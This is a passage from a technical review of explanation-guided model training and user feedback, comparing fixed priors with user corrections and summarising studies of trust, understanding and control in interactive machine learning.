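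Ying and colleagues later passed this test. On questions about artificial scenes, again with a shift in typical answers, their four objectives together raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%. The same training with random annotations gave 33.3%, so the content of the annotations mattered. With a stronger model, though, the gain was only about one point. The table shows the effect of each objective alone. Plausibility here is the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the human annotation, where 1 means the same order.

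| Objective | Accuracy on shifted questions | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3% | 0.09 |
| Invariance | 38.9% | 0.29 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9% | 0.16 |
| Alignment | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| All four | 43.8% | 0.23 |

Unlike in the clothing experiments, Alignment gave the largest single gain, possibly because these models received a list of detected objects instead of pixels, so an annotation could pick out a whole object. The shift was also in the questions, so any pressure to use the image may have helped. As before, Sufficiency improved the answers but made the explanations less plausible. The most accurate model had less plausible explanations than the model trained without annotations.

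Ying and colleagues analysed four million predictions to see when a plausible explanation indicates a correct answer. When explanations were highly faithful, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. When explanations were unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. This correlation does not prove that making faithful explanations more plausible would improve the answers. But it suggests that plausibility alone is a poor target, because training can raise it without keeping the explanations faithful.

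### Targets taken from physics

One reply is that the usual targets are too crude. A garment's outline, for example, shows where the garment is but not which parts of it determine the answer. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025) instead uses a target based on the physical cause of the signal.

Their network locates the tip of a crack in metal from measurements of how the surface moves under load. A known formula describes the stress around the tip. Near the tip, its dominant term is proportional to 1/√r, where r is the distance from the tip. The researchers fitted the formula to each sample and trained the network to put its attributions where the stress was high. One target for the attributions marked the high-stress area with a sharp edge, and another faded out gradually. For comparison, they used two deliberately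 misleading targets in the corners of the image. They trained ten networks for each target and ten with no target.

| Target | Validation loss | Valid outputs on new specimens | Faithfulness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stress, sharp edge | 0.67 | 94% | 0.36 |
| High stress, gradual | 0.67 | 67% | 0.31 |
| Misleading, one corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.59 |
| Misleading, two corners | 0.72 | 85% | 0.55 |
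| None | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60 |

The physical targets reduced both the loss and the faithfulness error, so constraining attributions can change what a network does when the target reflects a real cause. Dembinsky and colleagues accept this as an exception to their results.

The results with misleading targets, however, support the argument about proxies. Talies and colleagues moved the network's attributions towards a corner without worsening its predictions on the validation data, although less precisely than they moved them towards the stress field. They suggest that these networks benefited from ignoring noisy measurements along the crack.

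Physics did not determine how to draw the target either. On specimens with a different shape and load, the gradual target did worse on average than no target, with very large differences between runs. The measure of valid outputs is also weak, because any output counts as valid if the network marks exactly one connected patch, wherever that patch is. Few fields have a formula for where the evidence should be; radiology, for example, has none for pneumonia.

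### Constraints that reach beyond the training points

Another reply is that the penalty is more at fault than the target. The R4 penalty from Ghitu and colleagues applies to the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each training example. In the stepped pneumonia model, the tag's gradient is 1 along the steep part of the curve, so the penalty detects the shortcut if the neighbourhood includes inputs where the tag has faded by more than a quarter. The penalty also limits how far the prediction can move within that neighbourhood, so it constrains the model's behaviour as well as its explanation.

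This addresses the problem of the stepped model only for features that the mask covers and for changes within the neighbourhood. It does not help with a tint that affects the relevant pixels, because masking those pixels would also suppress the garment's shape. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test R4, so its results with a planted tint are unknown.

### Testing behaviour

Researchers can also keep the same training methods but test the model's behaviour instead of its explanations. To do this, they change the data and measure the effect on the predictions, rather than measuring where the attributions fall.

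The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same method. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to focus inside object masks and compared them with classifiers guided by rough regions from CLIP. On photos of pets, the overlap between attributions and objects was 67% to 80% with the masks and 3% to 5% with CLIP's regions. Faithfulness was better by more than a third. Yet average accuracy was higher with the masks in only half of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. Both methods often beat ordinary training, but the large improvement in the maps brought little further improvement in the predictions. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit is in the quality of attention. Their test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment could not show whether better maps protect against shortcuts.

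A fair test also needs controls. One uses random masks to check whether the content of the annotations matters. Another uses the same masks to alter the training images, without any penalty on explanations. Chen and colleagues tested the second control by replacing the background of each object with a plain colour or with part of another photo. Averaged over six settings, accuracy was 67.6% and 67.4% with the two kinds of altered images and 68.6% with their attribution penalty. A penalty can therefore improve accuracy more than altering images with the same masks does. But the advantage was small and did not appear in every setting, and the test used ordinary images in which the shortcut was unchanged.

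Some tests of behaviour are weak too. Ying and colleagues measured how models responded when ordinary test images kept only the important objects, lost those objects, or had unimportant ones changed. Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on shifted questions, and adding the three measures left it at 0.85. Beyond ordinary accuracy, passing these tests gave no further evidence that a model would perform well on new data.

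Accuracy on shifted data is a more direct measure, but developers have to obtain those data and know which shift to look for. Testing the pneumonia model on X-rays from a hospital without tags would show whether a correction had worked, but it would miss a second shortcut that both hospitals share, such as a scanner setting used mainly for very sick patients.

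## What users gain in understanding, trust and control

Tests on shifted data measure a correction's effect on the model but not on the user who makes it. Users can improve a model without understanding it, and they can feel in control of it even when their feedback doesn't change it. Several user studies have measured understanding, trust and the sense of control, mostly with simple models and tasks that need no expertise.

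### Editing the words in a mail sorter

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built EluciDebug, the email sorter that lets users edit the words it relies on. It uses a naive Bayes model, which estimates how likely each word is to appear in each folder and combines these probabilities with the sizes of the folders. The probability of a word in a folder is

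(p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and p is the number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. The sums run over all the words the model uses. The user sees a bar for each pair of word and folder, and dragging a bar up increases its p.

Suppose the model uses ten words, which together occur 90 times in each of the hockey and baseball folders. "Canadian" occurs three times in the hockey folder and once in the baseball folder, so its probabilities are 4/100 and 2/100, and each use of the word counts 2 to 1 in favour of hockey. If a user raises the word's p for hockey to 6, its hockey probability becomes 9/105, or 8.6%, and each use counts more than 4 to 1.

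If p stayed fixed, new training messages would gradually cancel this edit. With ten times as many messages and the same word frequencies, the probability would fall to 36/915, or 3.9%. EluciDebug therefore increases p in proportion to the data, here to 60, which keeps the probability at 8.6%. Kulesza and colleagues note that p acts as a Bayesian prior. User feedback in this system is therefore a prior that the user can revise at any time.

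The design follows seven principles, three about explanations and four about corrections.

| Principle | How EluciDebug applies it |
|---|---|
| Be sound (don't make the model look simpler than it is) | A word's size in an explanation reflects its effect on the calculation |
| Be complete | Users can see every word the model uses, and the folder sizes |
| Don't overwhelm | The model starts with only 10 words |
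| Be actionable | Users correct the model by editing the word list that explains it |
| Be reversible | Users can undo any number of edits |
| Always honour feedback | Edits take effect at once and keep their weight as data accumulate |
| Show incremental changes | Arrows mark changes in confidence, and a grey background marks changed predictions |

Completeness conflicts with the aim of not overwhelming people. Kulesza and colleagues could satisfy both because their model worked about as well with 10 words as with 50. Satisfying both is harder with an image network. Teso and colleagues, who list iteration as an eighth principle, write that no general method yet satisfies them all. Fixed priors can also violate these principles. For example, an explainer that excludes the hospital tag from every explanation of the pneumonia model is incomplete, however clear it seems to a radiologist.

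### What EluciDebug's users learned

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Participants had 30 minutes to make a model as accurate as possible at separating messages about hockey from messages about baseball. The model started with 10 labelled messages, and another 1,185 were available to label. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations in which they could only label messages.

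| Average per participant | Labels only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | – | 61 |
| F1 score, using the model's current word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score, using every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the model, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

EluciDebug's users made about 40% fewer changes than users of the labels-only model, and each change improved the F1 score about twice as much. The comparison is not quite even, because the labels-only model could use just 10 words at a time, while EluciDebug's users ended up with about 36. But giving the model more automatically chosen words had not helped in the researchers' own tests, so the users' choice of words probably mattered more than the number.

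The advantage reversed when the researchers rebuilt the models with every word from the labelled messages. The labels-only group, which had supplied almost four times as many labels, then had the better models. Editing words saves effort when labels are scarce, but it does not replace a large number of labels.

To measure understanding, the researchers gave participants three short messages about swimming and tennis and told them that these were the model's only training data. Participants then predicted how the model would classify 12 other messages and explained why. Only the reasons counted towards the score. The groups did about equally well when an obvious word decided the prediction. To notice a shortcut, however, someone needs to understand predictions decided by a word with no clear connection to the topic, and on these EluciDebug's users scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others 2.8.

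However, EluciDebug's users could see a list of the model's important words during this test and the other group could not, so part of the difference reflects what people could read from the list rather than what they had learned. Both groups did badly on questions about folder size, averaging 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8. EluciDebug had shown the effect of folder size in its explanation of every prediction, so including a fact in an explanation does not guarantee that people absorb it.

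Participants who understood the model better also tended to build better models, but the correlation was only 0.28. That figure covers both groups together, and EluciDebug's users scored higher on both measures, so it is weak evidence that understanding caused the improvement.

### Explanations without a way to respond

EluciDebug combines explanations with richer feedback, so its results can't separate their effects. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues varied the two separately, again with emails about hockey and baseball. They ran two experiments with 180 people each, one using a model that was about 76% accurate and the other a model that was about 94% accurate. Participants reviewed 20 emails. Some saw the three words that most influenced each prediction, and others saw only the prediction. Some could tell the model the correct topic, some could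 name the three words it should use, and some could give no feedback.

Afterwards they imagined using the model to sort their boss's emails. The table shows how many agreed that this would frustrate them.

| Feedback allowed | 76% model, no explanation | 76% model, explanation | 94% model, no explanation | 94% model, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% | 7% | 23% |
| Correct topic | 27% | 62% | 20% | 27% |
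| Important words | 23% | 48% | 20% | 10% |

With the weaker model, explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while the chance to give feedback did the opposite. People who saw explanations but could not give feedback were the most frustrated. However, the interaction between the two factors was not significant, so the two effects seem to add up, and there is no evidence that explanations do extra harm when feedback is missing. People who had both explanations and feedback were still more frustrated than people who had feedback alone.

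The weaker model had learned from only 16 emails, and its explanations showed this. About 77% of the words that participants suggested for an email were not among the model's top three for it. It is reasonable to trust such a model less, so the fall in trust may mean that the explanations worked. Users who want to rely on the model and developers who want them to use it may both dislike this loss of trust.

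With the stronger model, neither explanations nor feedback had a significant effect on frustration. Trust depended on the combination of explanations and feedback. People who had to name important words without seeing the model's own words trusted it less than people who saw no explanation and gave no feedback. People who saw explanations also felt they understood the stronger model better, but this is a weaker measure of understanding than the graded reasons that Kulesza and colleagues used.

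### When giving feedback lowers trust

Other experiments found that correcting a system can reduce trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photos, with boxes marking where a system had supposedly found human faces. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, with errors in 18 of the 90 photos. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

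One group corrected the system's boxes and was told that it would learn from their corrections between rounds. The other group only said whether each result was right, and was told that their answers would go to the researchers. The people who corrected boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, whether its accuracy rose or fell. Which group people were in accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

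Honeycutt and colleagues had expected feedback to increase trust in a system that improved, because in studies of human teams, people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input and less when the leader ignored it. To explain why it didn't, they suggest that people remember errors better than successes because correcting errors takes time and effort.

The two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed about the system, so either difference could have caused the result. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the two differences. Their first experiment used the same photos and kept accuracy at 80%. Participants either corrected the boxes or only judged them, and either were or weren't told that the system was learning, which made four conditions.

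Two further experiments used passages from history and computer science textbooks. A model classified each passage by subject and highlighted the five words that contributed most. Some participants gave the model no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also chose their own five words. The third experiment repeated the second with computer science students and varied the order of the passages.

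| Experiment | Participants | Effect of feedback on estimated accuracy | Effect of feedback on trust | Estimated accuracy over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in photos | 107 | Not significant | Not significant | Fell |
| Textbook passages, fixed order | 144 | Not significant | Not significant | Rose |
| Textbook passages, varied order | 94 | Not significant | Not significant | Rose |

The real accuracy was constant in all three experiments.

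Honeycutt and colleagues make a stronger claim in the abstract than these results support. They write that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when the task had an objectively correct answer, but that is what their 2020 study found. In the new photo experiment, feedback type significantly affected only perceived change. People who corrected boxes rated the system's change over the rounds more negatively. The test for estimated accuracy came close to the usual threshold of 0.05, with a p-value given as 0.050, though the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.057.

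The 2020 effect may still be real, because the four groups had only about 27 people each and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The experiment was also not an independent repeat, since Honeycutt and colleagues reused their 2020 data for two of the groups. What participants heard about the system's learning made no significant difference to any measure. The third experiment has a small discrepancy, in that its trust statistics fit 104 people, the number before the researchers excluded 10 for inattentive answers.

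### Objective and subjective corrections

Honeycutt and colleagues explain the difference between photos and text by how subjective the corrections are. A photo either has a face in a given place or it does not, so the user is correcting a faulty system's mistakes. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most in a passage, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the system to apply the user's own judgment.

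The idea is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly, as Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge. The tasks differed in other ways too. The text system explained its predictions, whereas a box around a face is closer to the prediction itself. Participants saw 45 passages but 90 photos. Everyone in the text experiments rated the highlighted words, so even the people who gave the model no feedback had to think about the reasons for its predictions. The text corrections were also partly objective, since each passage came from either a history book or a computer science book.

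The new photo experiment also found no significant effect on trust. The contrast to explain is therefore mainly between the 2020 study and the later text experiments, and no single analysis compared them. Even among people who gave no corrections, estimated accuracy fell over time for photos and rose for text, so feedback cannot be the main cause of that difference.

Smith-Renner and colleagues' results also fit the account badly. Whether an email is about hockey or baseball is about as objective as whether a photo contains a face, yet correcting the topic increased trust in the weaker model. Choosing important words is more subjective, but it made people rate the weaker model as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. Effort might explain the results better. Correcting a topic takes one click, while redrawing boxes or choosing three words takes longer and draws more attention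 to the error. A direct test would keep the task and the effort the same and vary only whether the correction has a single right answer.

The word-choosing group also trusted the weaker model more than people without feedback did, although they thought it was less accurate. Trust and perceived accuracy can therefore move in opposite directions, so a study that measures only one may mislead readers about the other.

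### How good the corrections are

Users' corrections can also be wrong. In the two face-finding studies by Pesenti and colleagues, people corrected boxes on blurred photos under time pressure. The final boxes covered 76% of the face on average in the first study and 78% in the second session of the second study. In the first study, the average was 88% on clear images but only 62% on difficult ones.

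Participants improved the boxes that started in the wrong place, raising their average coverage of the face from about 13% to 69%. But they also sometimes moved boxes that were already in the right place, which lowered the average for those boxes from 100% to 80%. Since 60% of the boxes were right at the start, average coverage across all boxes rose from 65% to 76%. If people made the same mistakes with a system that was right 80% of the time, their corrections would reduce the average from about 83% to 78%. Users can therefore do more harm than good when a system's explanations are mostly right, at least when the images are blurred and time is short.

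These errors matter in retraining. A box that covers 69% of a face is an incomplete mask, and in Friedrich and colleagues' tests, incomplete masks greatly reduced the benefit of counterexamples, but not that of a penalty on input gradients.

The order of the errors had little effect on trust. In the first study, people rated the system at about 3.1 out of 7 whether its errors came early, came late or were spread evenly. Those who saw most of the errors early were slightly less likely to leave a wrong box in place on a difficult image, which suggests that early failures made them more careful. Everyone in both studies gave corrections, so the results can't show whether giving corrections lowers trust.

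### Explanations shaped by fixed knowledge

None of these experiments tested explanations shaped by a fixed prior. The tests of KICE involved no users, and people in the user studies in *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* only ranked counterfactuals. A high rank shows that people prefer an explanation, but not that they can use it to predict what the model will do. This is weak evidence about understanding, and none of it shows whether a prior helps people notice a model's faults.

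Kulesza and colleagues' method for testing understanding could fill this gap. Suppose a radiologist sees explanations of the pneumonia model that mention only the opacity, then predicts the model's decision for four patients.

| Patient | Prediction after opacity-only explanations | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity and tag | Flag | Flag |
| Opacity only | Flag | No flag |
| Tag only | No flag | No flag |
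| Neither | No flag | No flag |

She would be right about three patients out of four and would probably feel that she understood the model. Her one error would be about the patient whose pneumonia the model misses. She would get a perfect score on a test that used only patients like those in the training data.

In Smith-Renner and colleagues' study, users lost trust in the weaker model when its explanations revealed strange words. A prior that removed those words would probably make the explanations less frustrating, but users would also lose the warning that the model was poor. A useful study would therefore compare the same model's explanations with and without the prior, and measure predictions as well as satisfaction.

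### Felt control and actual influence

Control has at least two meanings in this research: people may feel that a system responds to them, or their input may actually change what it does. The studies differ in how much real influence participants had.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a system that scores text records, such as descriptions of injured patients, and lets users directly influence the scores. A large language model compares records in pairs, and Attune looks for the set of scores that conflicts least with those comparisons. If a clinician decides that one patient's score should be 3, Attune keeps that score fixed and recalculates the others around it.

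| Study | Did participants' input change the system during the study? |
|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues (EluciDebug) | Yes, immediately |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues | No, the researchers applied it afterwards |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | No, the system was simulated |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026 | No, the updates were simulated |
| Pesenti and colleagues | No, the system was simulated |
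| Chopra and colleagues (Attune) | Yes, after each recalculation |

Simulation helps researchers tell whether people like having control or just like better results, which is hard to do when the system actually improves. But it also means that most of these experiments studied people's belief that they had control, or the work of giving feedback, rather than control itself.

Users can hold that belief even when their feedback has no influence on the system. In the 2020 face experiment, people who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system used their information correctly than people who saw no change, although the system used no information from either group. People apparently credited their own corrections for an improvement that the researchers had planned.

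Some people expect a model to learn even when they have given it no feedback. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' first experiment, 53% of participants who could not give feedback thought the model would now correctly classify an email it had got wrong before. Only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. Explanations did not significantly increase the expectation of improvement, although the researchers had thought a model that explained its mistakes might seem able to reflect on them.

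Users' feedback can improve a model even when they never see the improvement. When Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback afterwards, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 76.5% to an average of 86.2% with suggested words and 83.6% with corrected topics. The stronger model improved by only about one percentage point. Seeing explanations changed the value of the feedback by less than 0.2 points. The task was simple, and people knew which words indicated hockey without learning anything about the model. Explanations should matter more when users have to find a model's shortcut before correcting it, but this experiment did not test that.

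EluciDebug provides better evidence of both kinds of control. Its users' edits measurably changed the model, and one participant said, "I felt in control of all the settings." Labarta and colleagues' interviews are consistent with this, since most participants based their trust on how the model responded once they could steer it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly.

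The evidence for Attune is less complete. Eight experts in fields such as healthcare and law rated their sense of control at 4.0 out of 5 on average, but they had no other system to compare it with. In a separate accuracy test, Chopra and colleagues gave the same feedback to Attune and to a method that automatically rewrites the language model's instructions. The table shows how often each method gave injured patients the same score as clinicians did.

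| Feedback | Rewritten instructions | Attune |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 60% |
| One example for each score | 46% | 63% |
| Scoring rules | 78% | 86% |

Attune was more accurate in every row, but on these data feedback improved the other method more. With scoring rules, the other method gained 42 points and Attune gained 26. A more accurate method is therefore not necessarily more responsive to the user. In tests on essays, feedback improved Attune more, by 40 points with scoring rules compared with 29 for the other method.

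Attune's constraints also change the scores without changing the language model. The criteria shown to users come from the reasons the model generates for its comparisons, which Chopra and colleagues describe as after-the-fact rationalisations, not causes. An expert who edits a criterion can control the result without learning why the model made its original judgement. Some participants added a criterion, saw the system mark it false for every record, and took this to mean that the existing list was complete. It could also mean that the language model had failed to recognise the new criterion.

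Users' influence is harder to see with retraining than with a fixed score. Suppose the radiologist marks the hospital tag as irrelevant and the system reports that it has updated the pneumonia model. She can't tell from patients at the training hospitals whether the system used her correction, because their flags stay the same either way. A new explanation without the tag wouldn't show it either, since the stepped model also produces one. To find out whether she had any influence, she needs the scores from before and after the update for a patient with an opacity and no tag.

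## How feedback and fixed priors compare in effort, errors and timing

A user's correction and a fixed prior can lead to the same training penalty, but they differ in how much work they take, what happens if they are wrong, and when the knowledge reaches the model. Few experiments compare them directly, so most of the evidence comes from studies that varied only one.

### How many examples need annotations

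A prior takes little effort to specify if it fits in one sentence, like the plant biologist's rule that the background never matters. Both priors and feedback take a lot of work if someone has to draw a separate mask for each image, and the amount then depends on how many images need one.

A linear model needs masks for only a few patients. All patients share the same two weights, so penalising the tag for one patient lowers its weight for everyone. If only a fifth of the patients have masks, a developer can make the penalty five times as strong and still get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This isn't guaranteed to work for a neural network, because its gradient for the tag can be small for the patients with masks and large for the rest.

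Ghitu and colleagues tested this with R4, their penalty on the largest gradient near each example. On Decoy MNIST, they kept all the training images but gradually removed the masks. Worst-group accuracy fell quickly with the older gradient and perturbation penalties, while with Cert-R4 it hardly changed until no masks were left. They conclude that R4 can work with annotations on 20% of the training examples. When they removed images and masks together, Cert-R4 lost less than 10% accuracy on both Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM.

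The result for Cert-R4 is more convincing than the comparison with older methods. The researchers reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks, so the older methods lost masks and weight decay together, while Cert-R4 used no weight decay in this test. The reduced weight decay may be why the gradient penalty did badly here with few masks, although Friedrich and colleagues had needed only a few dozen. Ghitu and colleagues also point to the skin cancer images, fewer than half of which have masks, but only the images with coloured patches need masks, and those have them.

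Drawing masks for a fifth of the examples can still be a lot of work. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 20% means 12,000 masks, which would take about 33 hours at ten seconds each. Nobody had to draw the masks in these experiments, because the researchers had planted the squares themselves.

Teso and colleagues write that a handful of explanations from a person is often worth many labels. EluciDebug's users, for example, built better small models with a quarter as many labels. But this approach depends on people continuing to give feedback. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of conversational agents, one participant said they would stop giving feedback if the AI "gets basic things wrong more than twice". Another said they would give up after 15 to 20 minutes without success. These are a few people's accounts of using chatbots, but a retraining loop that takes hours per round would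 test their patience even more.

### What people say about an explanation

Most methods for learning from corrections assume that users will mark irrelevant features. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) instead asked what people would say if they could comment freely. Their model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000. They recruited 36 people through an online marketplace for small tasks and split them into three groups of 12. The first group labelled cases without help, the second saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the prediction and a bar chart of the five most important features.

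The third group wrote 258 comments in 480 trials. About 45% had no usable content, for example because they only agreed or disagreed with the model. The table shows what the others were about.

| Subject of the comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Giving a feature more or less weight | 81 |
| Removing or adding a feature, or reversing its effect | 28 |
| Ranking or comparing features | 12 |
| Combinations of features | 10 |
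| How the weights lead to a decision | 6 |
| Changes in the explanation over time | 5 |

CAIPI's corrections mark features as irrelevant, so they belong in the second row. A system that accepted only this kind of correction would discard at least 80% of the usable comments.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues describe natural feedback as incremental, incomplete, imprecise and heterogeneous. People who wanted to change weights usually mentioned only the feature that looked most wrong to them. Some returned to the same feature across cases until its weight seemed right. People rarely said how much a weight should change, writing, for instance, that marital status should count "somewhat less". In the pneumonia model, a penalty of strength 1 lowers the tag's weight from 0.5 to 0.33, and a penalty of strength 8 lowers it to 0.1. A radiologist who says "somewhat less" could mean either. The researchers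 suggest showing users the effect of each change immediately so they can adjust it.

A fixed prior has to be precise because training needs a mask and a penalty strength, which someone has to choose. Labels are precise too, but they convey little of what people know. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) cites an experiment in which users' feedback drew mainly on common sense and their knowledge of English, which labels alone may not convey efficiently.

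Simple ratings also contain some information about a model's errors, since participants in the third group rated explanations higher when the prediction was correct. The model in this study learned only from labels, not from the comments or ratings, so the study does not show how much such feedback would improve a model.

### Wrong priors and wrong corrections

A wrong prior affects every case it covers, whereas mistaken corrections may partly cancel out. Suppose a share q of corrections correctly mark the tag and the rest mark the opacity by mistake. With the same penalty strength as before, training minimises

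w₁² + w₂² + 8·(q·w₂² + (1 − q)·w₁²)

with w₁ + w₂ = 1, which gives the opacity a weight of 0.1 + 0.8q.

| Source of the penalty | Weight of opacity | Weight of tag | Patient with opacity but no tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior that names the tag | 0.9 | 0.1 | Flagged |
| Prior that names the opacity | 0.1 | 0.9 | Missed |
| Corrections, 70% of them right | 0.66 | 0.34 | Flagged |
| Corrections, 40% of them right | 0.42 | 0.58 | Missed |

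A correct prior gives the best model, followed by user corrections and then a wrong prior. Corrections help as long as more than half of them are right.

Users' mistakes do not always cancel out, though, because an explanation can mislead many people in the same way. In the income study, explanations helped people who knew the task well give better labels than those who saw only the prediction. People who knew less gave worse labels with explanations and more often agreed with the model when it was wrong. This finding is tentative because each group had only 12 people.

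A system can also count the same evidence twice when a user simply agrees with its explanation. Suppose the data give odds of 3 to 1 that a feature matters, and a user with no opinion of their own agrees after seeing the explanation. If the system treats this answer as independent evidence of equal strength, it will raise the odds to 9 to 1, although the answer adds no new information. A prior avoids this problem if its author did not take it from the same data.

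The kind of mistake also matters. Ghitu and colleagues trained R4 with four kinds of faulty mask on Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM. Masks that were too large lowered accuracy the most, while those that were too small had very little effect. Masks that were slightly out of place or far from the shortcut also lowered accuracy, especially on Decoy DERM, where the masks are larger. They conclude that annotators should put quality before quantity.

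In the pneumonia model, a large mask that covers both the tag and the opacity is harmful because the penalty applies equally to both, and the weights return to 0.5 each. The unrelated masks in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment were a milder test because they covered neither the digit nor the square. A radiologist who is unsure where a shortcut ends is therefore better off drawing the mask too small than too large, at least if the system uses a gradient penalty rather than counterexamples.

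*Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) compares wrong priors with limited feedback more directly. The researchers wanted to choose, from many accurate models, the one that people find easiest to follow. Developers usually use a fixed stand-in for this, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree. To simulate what happens when that stand-in is wrong, the researchers treated one measure as the truth, then ranked the models either by a different measure or by the true one calculated on only a few cases.

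The wrong measure sometimes ranked the best model far down the list. The right measure did better even with few cases, although neural networks needed more cases than decision trees. In these simulations, the only source of error was the small number of cases. Real people add much more error, and in a pilot study with online workers, responses varied so much that the method was not worthwhile.

### Faults foreseen and faults noticed

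A prior can prevent harm from the first day, but only harm from faults that someone foresaw. In the income study, people who saw the prediction without an explanation commented mostly on the person's job, while those who saw the bar chart commented on a wider range of features and often picked out weights that surprised them, such as those for gender or marital status. Seeing an explanation apparently reminds people of things they know but would not have thought to write down in a prior.

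However, people respond mainly to what is on the screen. Only one participant who saw the bar chart suggested a feature that it did not show. A user who sees only the top five features is unlikely to mention the sixth, but a prior can cover a feature that no explanation has displayed.

Users can take a long time to notice a fault from the model's mistakes. Suppose one patient in a hundred has an opacity but no tag. A radiologist who reviews 50 random patients has about a 40% chance of seeing such a patient. She could notice the fault much sooner from a faithful explanation of the model's prediction for any flagged patient.

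The stage of training also affects how useful people's answers are. In the income study, 20 labels raised an early model's accuracy by about 12 to 14 percentage points but had almost no effect on a model already trained on 200. People's own accuracy fell from 62–67% to 54–59% because the later model selected harder cases for them to label. These figures are for labels; corrections to explanations mostly still worked after long training in Friedrich and colleagues' tests.

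### Healthcare experts and automatic corrections

The experiments that come closest to comparing user control with fixed procedures used a system for predicting diabetes. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) let healthcare workers change the model's training data in two ways. In manual configuration, the workers removed variables or set upper and lower limits on their values. In automated configuration, they chose from a list of common data problems, such as outliers or too few diabetic patients, and algorithms corrected them.

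The researchers tested the system with 70 people, most of them under 30, and interviewed another 30 people. Participants had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. The table shows the share of attempts that raised accuracy above its starting value, grouped by what the explanations covered.

| Explanations shown | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 0.64 | 0.43 |
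| Model only | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Manual changes succeeded more often than automated ones in every group and took less time per success. Showing both kinds of explanation led to the most accurate models but felt like more work. The comparison between manual and automated changes is uncertain because everyone could use both and may have tried them at different times or for different problems.

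In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) randomly assigned 37 healthcare experts to each of the two methods. All 74 saw both kinds of explanation and had ten minutes to improve the model.

| Measure | Manual | Automated | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who raised the model's accuracy | 84% | 67% | Below 0.001 (comparing final accuracy) |
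| Share of attempts that raised accuracy | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.005 |
| Mouse clicks | More | Fewer | Below 0.001 |
| Change in trust | Not significant | Not significant | 0.90 |
| Change in self-rated understanding | Smaller rise | Larger rise, not significant | 0.09 |
| Change in tested understanding | Significant rise | Rise, not significant | 0.68 |

The manual group used more clicks and built more accurate models, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many times they retrained the model. Scores on the test of understanding rose significantly only in the manual group, but the difference between the groups' gains was far from significant, so the result does not show that manual control taught people more. Trust hardly changed in either group and did not correlate significantly with the accuracy people achieved.

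This study compares feedback with priors only indirectly, because the automated corrections were generic and contained no medical knowledge. The data have many impossible zeros, such as a blood pressure of zero in a living patient. A nurse can recognize these errors and exclude the records by raising the lower limit. A developer could write the same rule in advance as a prior. The study shows that experts' knowledge can be more useful than standard data cleaning, but not that the knowledge has to come as feedback.

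The study's measure of success would also miss the removal of a shortcut. Excluding the hospital tag from the pneumonia data would count as a failed attempt, because accuracy at the training hospitals would not rise. Repeated attempts can make success look more common than it is. If a useless change had a one-in-three chance of raising the score, about 70% of people would see at least one increase in three independent tries. That would affect both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them.

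### Records, reversals and responsibility

Some participants worried about having too much control. One person in the manual group of the 2025 study wrote that incorrect changes to medical data "can be too risky". In the EXMOS interviews, six of the ten people who saw only explanations of the model feared that wrong settings would lead to poor predictions. Three of the 30 interviewees wanted a change history that let them undo changes, and four wanted colleagues to help approve changes.

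None of the experiments compared priors and feedback on accountability, but priors are easier to document. Someone can date, sign and review a single statement such as "The hospital tag is irrelevant, with a penalty of strength 8." Hundreds of user corrections are harder to review, and the system has to record who made each one and what that person saw at the time.

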